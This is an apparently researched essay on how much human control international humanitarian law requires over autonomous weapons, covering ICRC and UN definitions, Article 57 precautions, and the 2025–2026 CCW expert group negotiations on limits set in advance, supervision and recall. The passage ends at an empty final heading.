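# How much human control over lethal weapons: limits set in advance, constant supervision, or the ability to take back control

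## Autonomous weapons and three ways to keep a human in charge

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than artificial intelligence. A land mine is a crude example, since once it is laid, whatever steps or drives on it sets it off. Some warships carry automatic guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds of their approach, and some tanks have systems that do the same to incoming rockets. Some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive on a target, can find that target themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* classes all of these as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with an autonomous mode.

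According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far used most autonomous weapons narrowly, typically against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can step in. Mines are the exception, and the harm they caused led states to ban some types and restrict others. The ICRC also sees limits on the use of other autonomous weapons loosening as militaries build AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

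States, lawyers and engineers have long disagreed about how much human control autonomous weapons need. People can set limits before releasing a weapon, watch it throughout and veto its actions, or keep the ability to take back control when something changes. Choosing among these requires a clear understanding of what the weapon does once nobody is steering it.

### From activation to strike

Once a person activates the weapon, it may strike on its own. Its sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radar emissions. A processor, or in a mine a simple fuse, checks the readings against a target profile, the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as a target. A profile might combine the infrared signature and usual speed of one type of armoured vehicle. When the readings match, the weapon fires, dives or explodes. AI can do the matching,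 but many existing weapons work without it. The ICRC objects to the common description of the weapon as "deciding" at this point, because a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, however much machinery comes between that decision and the explosion.

Suppose an officer releases a weapon to search a valley for two hours for targets that match a tank profile. The officer knows the profile, the search area and when the search ends, but not which tank will trigger the strike, or where or when, and so cannot know who will be standing next to it. Better reconnaissance would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it, because the trigger has not happened yet. With an ordinary guided bomb, by contrast, a person chooses the specific building and the time of the strike.

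A profile also captures only appearances, while legal protection often depends on facts that sensors can't detect. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus can be a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard but not after it returns to civilian use, even though its shape and heat are the same. A warship poses less of a problem because it is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military in itself. Autonomous weapons can also make errors or be deceived. Because an enemy has every reason to spoof their sensors or hack their software, the ICRC considers them inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

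These gaps matter because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require all feasible care, before and during the attack, to verify targets, limit civilian harm and call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

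### What the definitions cover

States discuss these weapons in Geneva in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

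The draft definition that states debated in September 2025 had dropped the verb "identify", leaving only "select and engage". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, listed "identify" among the most debated issues of that session. The Chair's team then restored the word, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A weapon has to perform every listed function to fall under the definition, so each added verb may exclude some weapons.

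The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026; The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. Shortly before the adoption, the Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained for the record how the group understood its definition. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but had not adopted them. The definition covers what a weapon can do and leaves open how people control it, so a naval gun with an automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even when its crew approves every shot by hand.

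The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The Chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that personnel have identified. A weapon stays inside the definition if it works from a category of targets and the system determines what to strike within that category. On this reading, missiles that a commander sends against a column of tanks already found on a road would fall outside the definition, while missiles sent to look for tanks in a valley would fall inside it.

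Delegates had argued over the word order on the session's first day. In the United Nations' transcript of that morning, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair explained that he had avoided "group of specific targets" because it would mean treating every member of the group as an individual target. Bangladesh wanted each member treated that way. In the United Nations' transcript of the afternoon meeting (2026), its delegate feared that the Chair's phrase could allow a system to pick individual targets from a broader category. Ireland criticized the exclusion itself as a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. The Chair's later explanation partly addresses Bangladesh's concern, since a weapon that chooses targets within a category is no longer excluded. But it does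 not address Ireland's point about time, although a formation that someone identified at noon may have civilians in it by evening.

None of this is binding yet. The Chair called the text a working characterization, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that states agreed in November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

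The ICRC's definition, shorter than the UN's, describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. The US Defense Department defines the term in almost the same way. The ICRC also specifies the mechanism, sensor input and a generalised target profile, and omits the words "identify" and "lethal". Its definition plainly covers mines, while the UN wording raises the question of whether a mine "identifies" anything. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen, as well as software that only advises a human. In practice the ICRC and UN definitions overlap heavily. In August 2026 the ICRC called the UN draft's version "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it.

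### Three control arrangements

Because the definitions concern what a weapon can do, they do not specify who decides what, and when, as it is used on a particular mission. The control arrangement specifies this, and it has three main forms.

With pre-set limits, people restrict the targets, area, time and number of strikes before activation, and the weapon needs no further human input. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches an area for radar emissions and dives on their source, works this way. The effectiveness of this control depends on how well the person who sets the limits can foresee the next few hours.

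Constant supervision means that a human watches the weapon throughout and must approve, or can veto, each strike. The crew of a ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, can work this way. This form of control depends on the operator's attention and on having enough time to decide in the seconds before the incoming missile arrives.

When a human keeps the ability to take back control, nobody has to watch the weapon continuously, but somebody can redirect, stop or disable it after activation. For example, operators can send newer versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile to a different target in mid-flight, although people choose its targets and it is not normally an autonomous weapon in the sense above. Taking back control requires a working link to the weapon and someone who learns in time that the situation has changed.

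Real weapons often combine these three kinds of control. A ship's gun may have an operator who can veto its shots, but it also sits on a fixed mounting and fires only at objects that approach in a certain way, and the crew can switch it off. Removing one kind of control does not necessarily leave the weapon uncontrolled, but it makes the others more important.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, officials and journalists mostly describe human control with a different vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until the human acts, "on the loop" if it will strike unless the human intervenes, and "out of the loop" if the human has no part after activation. Constant supervision can fit either of the first two, depending on whether the operator approves strikes or vetoes them. The phrases are useful but imprecise. An essay in Providence, an American magazine, illustrates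 this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991.

A fighter pilot firing an AMRAAM missile first uses the aircraft's radar to find a "track", a moving object in the air, and establishes that it is hostile. The pilot then releases the missile, which flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and computes the best course to intercept it. The same launch has a human in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's choice of track and decision to fire, but not if the loop is only the missile's choice of course. An official's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means very little unless it specifies which loop. Under the UN group's definition, the AMRAAM used in this way would probably not be an autonomous weapon, since the pilot has determined the specific target.

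The essay also objects that the loop is the machine's, so the phrase starts from the machine's task and fits the human in around it, when planners ought to define the human's task first. That is a fair warning about priorities, but it is a weaker objection than the first. Planners who start from the human's task may still need a short way of saying who acts last before a strike.

### Sharkey's five levels

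The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, presents a finer scale in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He adapted it from engineering research on how people supervise machines. That research goes back to a 1978 report on undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, who ranked ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. At the low end, the person does the work. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves; one step higher, it goes ahead unless the person stops it. The top four steps differ mainly in what the computer reports afterwards. Although useful for operating an undersea robot, this distinction doesn't help someone targeted by a missile, and Sharkey's scale combines the four steps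 into one level.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human examines the target and starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software offers a list of targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | Software picks one target and a human approves it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software picks the target and attacks unless a human vetoes it within a short time | Unacceptable |
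| 5 | Software picks the target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though it puts a human in the loop by anyone's usage. People making quick judgements jump to a coherent story and ignore missing evidence. They may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter, for example, because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf among his goats. When a computer proposes the target, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to the problem. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

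That evidence supports caution about level 3 more than outright rejection. Sharkey accepts level 2 if the human has time and attention to deliberate, but warns that a ranked list invites the same bias. It is not obvious why approval at level 3 could never meet that condition if the human had the same time and information.

The scale is also limited as a way to compare control arrangements because it grades what the human does about each target and ignores restrictions set in advance. A mine that lies in a field for thirty years and a munition that searches for warships for twenty minutes in an empty stretch of sea are both at level 5. Sharkey would accept that result, because his conditions for adequate control include full awareness of the target area when a specific attack begins and the ability to perceive and react to changes since the planning. Limits set in advance cannot provide that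 ability to react on their own.

Sharkey offers these as conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Richard Moyes trace the phrase to two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising substantive control. They deliberately leave much between these two cases open, and treat the word "meaningful" as a marker that the idea still needs a shared definition. They call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a potential for timely intervention, and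 accountability.

Roff and Moyes set a looser standard for intervention than Sharkey does. They allow a human, "another system" or a process to intervene, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A timer that shuts a weapon down after twenty minutes could meet their standard but not Sharkey's, which requires a commander or operator able to see and respond. Article 36 asked for meaningful control "over individual attacks", which may be stricter, depending on what counts as one attack when a single activation can lead to several strikes. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this diverge.

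## What the law of war requires a human to decide, and when

What counts as one attack matters because the main duties of IHL apply to each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists most of the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. The United States is not a party to the Protocol. But in *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, treat Article 57 as customary law, which binds states even if they are not parties to the treaty.

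Article 57 does not mention autonomous weapons or limit the time between a human's last decision and the strike. Some of its provisions are stricter than others.

| Provision | Duty | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians during military operations | None |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Verify that the targets are military objectives | "Everything feasible" |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | "All feasible precautions" |
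| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | None |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | None in the treaty text |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians whom the attack may affect | Unless circumstances do not permit |
| 57(3) | Among targets of similar military value, attack the one least dangerous to civilians | When a choice is possible |
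| 57(4) | At sea or in the air, take precautions against civilian losses | "All reasonable precautions" |

Article 57(2)(b) causes the most trouble for autonomous weapons. Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* quotes its text: an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duties in 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but 57(2)(b) does not specify who must act, and it does not contain the word "feasible". The ICRC's wording, based on its own study of customary law, is milder and requires doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. If nobody can reach the weapon, the treaty text still requires the attack to stop, but under the ICRC's wording a person with no means of stopping it may have done everything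 feasible.

Both versions depend on something becoming "apparent", which seems to favour an attacker who does not monitor the attack. The ICRC partly addresses this by requiring attackers to keep gathering information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia also says attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changing circumstances. But the ICRC's online casebook acknowledges that what the duties in Article 57 mean in practice often remains controversial.

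Quéguiner, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, considers that customary law certainly prescribes more detailed measures for the sea and the air than the treaty does. On that view, the treaty's looser wording there does not exempt weapons that target ships or missiles.

### What "feasible" means

Several treaties on particular weapons count a precaution as feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the situation the attacker faces at that moment, which covers humanitarian as well as military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher treat this as a test of reasonableness, under which an attacker has to accept more risk for the sake of civilians only if a reasonable attacker in a similar position would. In their example, a drone could fly ahead of an autonomous weapon to narrow down where enemy forces are. The attacker should send the drone if it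 would measurably improve identification, but may hold it back if the danger to the drone outweighs the gain or if it could be more useful elsewhere.

The ICRC accepts the same definition but adds that using an autonomous weapon cannot by itself excuse failing to take a precaution. Judging what was feasible must include what would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a munition with a data link was available and would have worked, an attacker who releases one without a link cannot simply argue that stopping it was not feasible.

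### When the attack begins

Which duties fall before activation and which after depends on when the attack starts. The ICRC argues that an attack occurs each time a weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object, and that the attack starts when a human activates the weapon. It cites as precedent a CCW protocol on mines, under which several rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

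UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, consulted officials and scholars in four regions between November 2024 and March 2025. Afina reports that they did not agree on whether autonomous weapons change the time span of an attack, though many counted the weapon's activation and flight as part of the attack. More generally, in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) trace many of the differences between states to older disputes about IHL, which autonomous weapons amplify.

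If an attack starts when people activate the weapon, they must finish verifying the target and weighing the harm by then, because the weapon will not pause for a later decision. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack then applies the whole time the weapon is searching, not just for the second or two between detection and explosion.

### Verifying, weighing and choosing in advance

An attacker can verify a target before activating a weapon only if the target's legal status will last until the strike. The ICRC thinks this is realistic for military objectives by nature, such as enemy submarines, but much less so for civilian vehicles temporarily carrying soldiers. Verifying people in advance is harder still, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds.

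Schmitt and Thurnher would have a human decide beforehand how much doubt about a target is acceptable, rather than restrict targets in this way. The threshold would be set so that the weapon holds fire wherever a reasonable attacker would. If a sensor detected a child-sized figure, for instance, that would lower the estimated probability that the figure is a combatant. They concede that measuring doubt precisely will be "highly challenging" for software. A threshold also doesn't help with facts that the sensors can't detect.

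Weighing civilian harm looks better suited to early judgement, since the proportionality rule concerns what the attacker expects. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attacker has not broken the rule, as long as five deaths were not excessive for the expected military advantage.

The military advantage of destroying a target also changes with the circumstances. A tank firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far from the front, and a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Armed forces have a procedure for estimating civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the buildings nearby and the likely presence of people. Software could run this procedure, but the procedure doesn't measure the target's military value. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest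 that a human could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target before the weapon is released. They consider one civilian death for one enemy tank generally reasonable in high-intensity war. If the fighting at the time doesn't justify even one civilian death, and the commander can't change the limit, the commander should not use the weapon.

Setting a fixed number of this kind can be a real human judgement, but only about tanks in general. The ICRC requires users to weigh each expected strike separately, unless the strikes belong together, as when several munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system. So the value of one strike can't justify excessive harm from an unrelated one, even when both result from the same activation.

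An attacker has to choose a weapon before activating it, and the two camps nearly agree on what the law requires of that choice. Schmitt and Thurnher call this requirement the key to the whole controversy. On their account, an attacker may lawfully use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available system could achieve the objective with less civilian harm. They accept danger to a human operator as one reason to reject an alternative. The ICRC adds that if a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the attacker may have to use a slower one that would allow a human to prevent civilian harm.

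### The Red Cross argument: judging every possible strike

The ICRC's central argument concerns what a user can know at activation. It has five steps.

1. The duties of IHL fall on human beings, who remain accountable for whether an attack is lawful.
2. An autonomous weapon needs no further human decision once it is active, so people must make their legal assessment by the moment of activation.
3. At that moment the user does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly where or when.
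4. The user therefore can't assess the actual strike, and must instead make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole active period. This includes allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.
5. Nobody can do that unless the possibilities are few, which requires strict limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

Under this argument, limits set in advance are legally necessary rather than just good practice. An officer who can't describe what might plausibly cross the search area in the next two hours has not made the assessment. The ICRC compares using a weapon without that knowledge to "blind firing".

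Step 2 establishes only the latest time by which a person must make a first assessment, and leaves open whether that assessment is enough. The weapon does not need another human decision, but a supervised weapon still allows one, and an operator who watches it can keep assessing until shortly before the strike.

Under a strict reading of Step 4, a single foreseeable unlawful strike among a hundred lawful ones would rule out the mission. The step requires anticipating only what is "reasonably foreseeable", so even a perfect assessment will miss some changes. The ICRC recognises this and infers from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own.

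### The case for judgement before release

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people still exercise the judgement IHL requires when a weapon is autonomous, but they do so earlier. People first exercise it when they program the weapon, turning their views about acceptable doubt and harm into values that software can apply. The "decisive juncture" comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander must understand the weapon's range, blast and built-in values, and then decide whether it will behave lawfully in that place at that time. After release, the weapon only checks whether it has reached a condition for holding fire. Schmitt and Thurnher compare these conditions to the rules of engagement that soldiers receive.

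The legal test is then whether the commander's decision was reasonable. That depends on how many features of the battlefield the weapon can assess and how accurately, how quickly the surroundings change, and whether the weapon's settings suited those surroundings. This test is less strict than the ICRC's because it applies to the decision as a whole and does not require an assurance about every possible strike. Schmitt and Thurnher defend it by arguing that IHL has never required perfection of human soldiers either.

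They also move closer to their critics by conceding that the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and "the less reasonable the decision" to use it generally becomes. For example, civilians may change how they move through an area after planners have studied it but before the strike. If a weapon will operate underwater or under heavy jamming, commanders should assume that launch is their last chance to exercise judgement. Neither author says how long is too long, and they wrote in 2013, when they could still say that no such weapon had moved beyond the design stage.

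Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, finds it "far from clear" that IHL requires any minimum of human control over weapons that learn. Under a test she adapts from the legal scholar Alan Schuller, no human control is required during deployment if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua would add a duty to program the weapon for the best achievable compliance. Her case rests on what future learning systems might do. The ICRC, by contrast, considers a weapon probably indiscriminate by nature if its functioning can change after activation in ways the user did not foresee.

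### A civilian truck after ten minutes

General principles like these are easier to compare when applied to a particular case. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) reports that there has been relatively little work on how IHL applies when armed forces deploy these weapons. To support that work, the institute has published 43 scenarios with legal questions but no answers. In a simpler case, an officer releases a weapon to search a valley for tanks for two hours, and ten minutes after activation a civilian truck drives into the valley.

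If the weapon reliably distinguishes trucks from tanks, and the truck stays well away from any tank, the attack remains lawful on either view after the truck arrives.

Suppose that the target profile describes troop carriers, and that the truck looks like one. For the ICRC, the attack was indiscriminate from activation, before the truck appeared, if the officer could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably reach the same result by asking whether the weapon's settings suited a valley with a road through it. In their similar example from the air, it would be unlawful to leave off the sensors that distinguish civilian aircraft if such aircraft might be present.

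The truck might instead stop beside a real tank. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's scheme, the weapon holds fire if it estimates more civilian harm than its threshold allows, so the judgement made before release still governs the strike. But the weapon may not detect a family under the truck's canvas roof. Under the ICRC's approach, the officer would ask beforehand whether traffic could come near a tank during those two hours and, if so, would shorten the search, shrink the area or use a different weapon.

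The two approaches differ most clearly when nobody could have foreseen the truck. Suppose the road has been closed for months, and shelling in a nearby town suddenly drives families onto it. Both approaches would accept the decision to activate the weapon as lawful, since both judge it by what was reasonable to expect. If a scout then reports the truck and the officer can still reach the weapon, Article 57(2)(b) requires the officer to call off any strike that has become unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves envisage adjusting a weapon remotely after reports of displaced civilians. Without a link to the weapon, the officer knows that the next strike may be unlawful but cannot stop it.

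### Whether the law requires a means of recall

Whether that officer has broken the law depends on whether Article 57 requires a means of recall or only requires using one where it exists. The narrower reading is supported by the fact that armies have always fired weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells, which are not unlawful for that reason. The customary wording, "everything feasible", fits this practice. But the comparison with a shell gets weaker the longer a weapon stays active. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for anything new to become apparent, while the weapon over the valley searches for two hours.

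The ICRC maintains that autonomous weapons need a design that lets the user monitor the situation and deactivate them in time, so that the user can fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. It makes an exception for a weapon that does not allow this, but such a weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. So even the ICRC does not consider recall indispensable for every weapon. In the case of the truck, however, such a mechanism is a poor substitute for recall, because one set for two hours would not stop the weapon at minute ten.

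Participants in the UNIDIR consultations proposed fail-safe features that would let commanders cancel or suspend an attack. Afina lists these among possible good practices, not as settled law. Some participants went further and argued that a weapon able to attack individual people with no human oversight would breach the duty of "constant care" in Article 57(1). That duty would provide a legal basis for requiring that commanders be able to call off an attack, without limiting the requirement to what is "feasible", but Afina notes that the practical meaning of constant care is much disputed. Hua opposes a blanket requirement that humans be able to override a weapon at any time, because human control might in future make some learning weapons worse at sparing civilians.

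The strongest basis for a duty to have a means of recall is the attacker's choice of weapon. Where two autonomous weapons would both do the job and only one allows rapid intervention, the ICRC holds that the duty to minimise civilian harm may require the attacker to choose that one. On this reasoning, if the officer in the valley made a mistake, it was made before activation, in choosing a weapon that could not be recalled when a recallable one would have worked. If no recallable weapon was available, or if jamming would have cut its link anyway, Article 57 does not clearly forbid the release, and the civilians' protection depends on how well the officer predicted what would happen over the next two hours.

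### The Chair's three questions

At an online consultation on 28 May 2025, the Chair of the GGE asked states and observers whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. He also asked whether the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" covers more indirect control, such as control before the weapon selects a target. Finally, he asked which factors should determine how much control a weapon needs, and when.

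*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany did not consider direct control always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects its target. France likewise stressed programming and limits on the mission, but added that an operator must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability and that some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivation where feasible. Russia counted timely intervention and limits on targets, duration and area as forms of control, and wanted each state to choose among them. The ICRC asked for control over the weapon's effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, rather than direct control at all times.

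Others wanted a human role closer to the strike. Austria insisted on human control during both development and engagement. For Mexico, control included the ability to intervene when the situation on the ground has changed, which covers the case of the truck. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, held that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because they have to weigh civilian harm in quickly changing surroundings. It added that a kill switch's usefulness depends on how much time an operator has to use it, and that limits become less useful the further ahead people set them. What Schmitt and Thurnher concede about time supports that last point, though they would not accept that people must always make the judgement close to the strike.

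Several states also disputed whether the law requires human control. The United States called it one of several ways to comply with IHL. Australia agreed that it is not a separate duty, but supported the Chair's phrase as a compromise. The United Kingdom agreed with the United States on the law but still considered human control essential for compliance. Austria replied that the Chair's phrase stays close to existing law, and cited Article 57(2).

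Ireland named the surroundings, the type of target, and the weapon's abilities and predictability as reasons for more or less control. A weapon on the open sea, with few civilians about, might need less direct control than one in a city. Human Rights Watch objected that the level of human judgement and control should determine which settings are acceptable, not the other way round. It also warned that a weapon built for empty places is likely to spread to others or be misused. Human Rights Watch's order makes practical sense for a commander with a particular weapon in hand. If the weapon has no communications link, the commander has to ask where so little control could be enough.

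## National rules and the 2026 UN text on human control

No treaty on autonomous weapons settles that commander's question. Today the commander must follow IHL, including the treaties that the commander's state has joined, and that state's policies and orders. The closest international answer is a set of "elements of an instrument", which the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The text has no legal force, but the United States, Russia and China all joined the consensus, and further talks will probably start from it.

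### The draft of December 2025

Since 2024 the group had worked from a "rolling text" that the Chair kept revising. The GGE on LAWS marked the version of 18 December 2025 as provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. Under this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful, and states should ensure it through five measures:

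- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethics.
- Limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning in real time.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
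- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Most of this sets limits in advance, and none of it requires anyone to watch the weapon. The fourth measure comes closest to requiring an ability to take back control, but because it says "and/or", a state can choose a timer instead. With a two-hour timer, even the unreachable munition over the valley would have satisfied that measure.

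### "Control and human judgement"

In the final week the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel argued that the original phrase, read as a single concept, suggests that a human keeps controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the change. It regarded human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that compliance may require, and human judgement as the critical part.

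Pakistan objected that only people can take control measures, since people draw the perimeter, set the target profile and keep the means to deactivate the weapon. Dropping "human" before "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway was also "very skeptical", but would accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs preserved what it meant by human control.

The next sentence drew more objections. The Chair had proposed that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with IHL. Norway took this to mean that a determination before activation is enough. It said this is sometimes true, but the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph with an honest prediction,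 even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. For example, an officer who plans thoroughly and then releases a munition that has no communications link has shown care but lacks the capacity to stop it.

Ireland wanted to add that people must remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. Singapore replied that this implied constant human control, which it called impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a last abort point, the latest moment when an order to stop can still prevent the strike. It added that a weapon's own software might still abort an attack when a human no longer could.

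Norway read the Irish wording as requiring less: if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. On this reading Singapore's example is less of a problem, because few new legal questions are likely to arise in the seconds before an interception. Finland's point matters only near the end of an attack and has little bearing on a two-hour search. Even on Norway's reading, it would be hard to justify using a weapon that nobody can contact to conduct a long search in a place where civilians may appear.

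The ICRC maintained that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Under this view, limits set in advance could be sufficient if they actually contain those effects.

Delegates took these paragraphs into an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. A week later, states discussed the outcome in a committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, where the treaty's parties decide on future work. In the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair listed among the agreed elements a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, with a specification of how people exercise them. Italy described that control as direct or indirect. Neither the Chair nor Italy mentioned a duty to retain the capacity to intervene. The group thus accepted indirect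 control, and a commander does not depart from the agreed text merely by relying on limits set in advance.

### What the group dropped

Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Some provisions in the December draft had already been removed.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restriction of use to "military objects" | Absent from the July draft |
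| Limit on the number of engagements | Absent from the Chair's proposal in the final week |
| Duty to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed by the Chair on 3 September |
| Ban on use when the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited | Missing from the adopted report, according to Brazil |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Missing from the adopted report, according to Panama and Cuba |
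| No significant change by the weapon to its own mission parameters | Limits of this kind still missing, according to France |

The restriction to military objects is probably the most important loss for someone setting limits before release. The ICRC understood it as a restriction to military objectives by nature, whose status is less likely to change before the strike. Read literally, the word "objects" would also have kept the weapons from targeting people. In August and again during the final session, the ICRC asked for the restriction to be restored. Brazil, Panama and Cuba did not mention its return when they discussed the adopted report. Without it, the UN text leaves a commander free to consider targets such as commandeered buses, subject to the general rules of IHL.

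Denmark welcomed the Chair's deletion of the limit on engagements, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway argued that a weapon's results are more likely to stay in line with the commander's intent if it needs fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes. Such a cap can bring a human back into the decision without requiring anyone to watch continuously. The Chair's proposal kept the broader term "scale of operation". That term covers the number of strikes, as Norway accepted, but it does not prompt a planner to set a limit on them.

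The Chair removed the provision on manufacturing for a more technical reason, the choice between "shall" and "should". According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the matter to possible negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the decision but were willing to continue.

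Brazil also regretted the absence of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had appeared in all previous versions. The July draft did include those words, as the ICRC's working paper shows, but the December draft did not. The December draft did ask states to test the weapons and make sure that people understood their limits. The Chair still described the adopted elements as requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker condition than reliability, since an operator may understand that a weapon is erratic.

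Dropping a prohibition from a non-binding text does not repeal the law behind it. According to the ICRC, the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate or limit follows from the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Panama stated for the record that the elements cannot weaken those rules. The deletion therefore does not permit commanders to use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate.

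### A checklist or a menu

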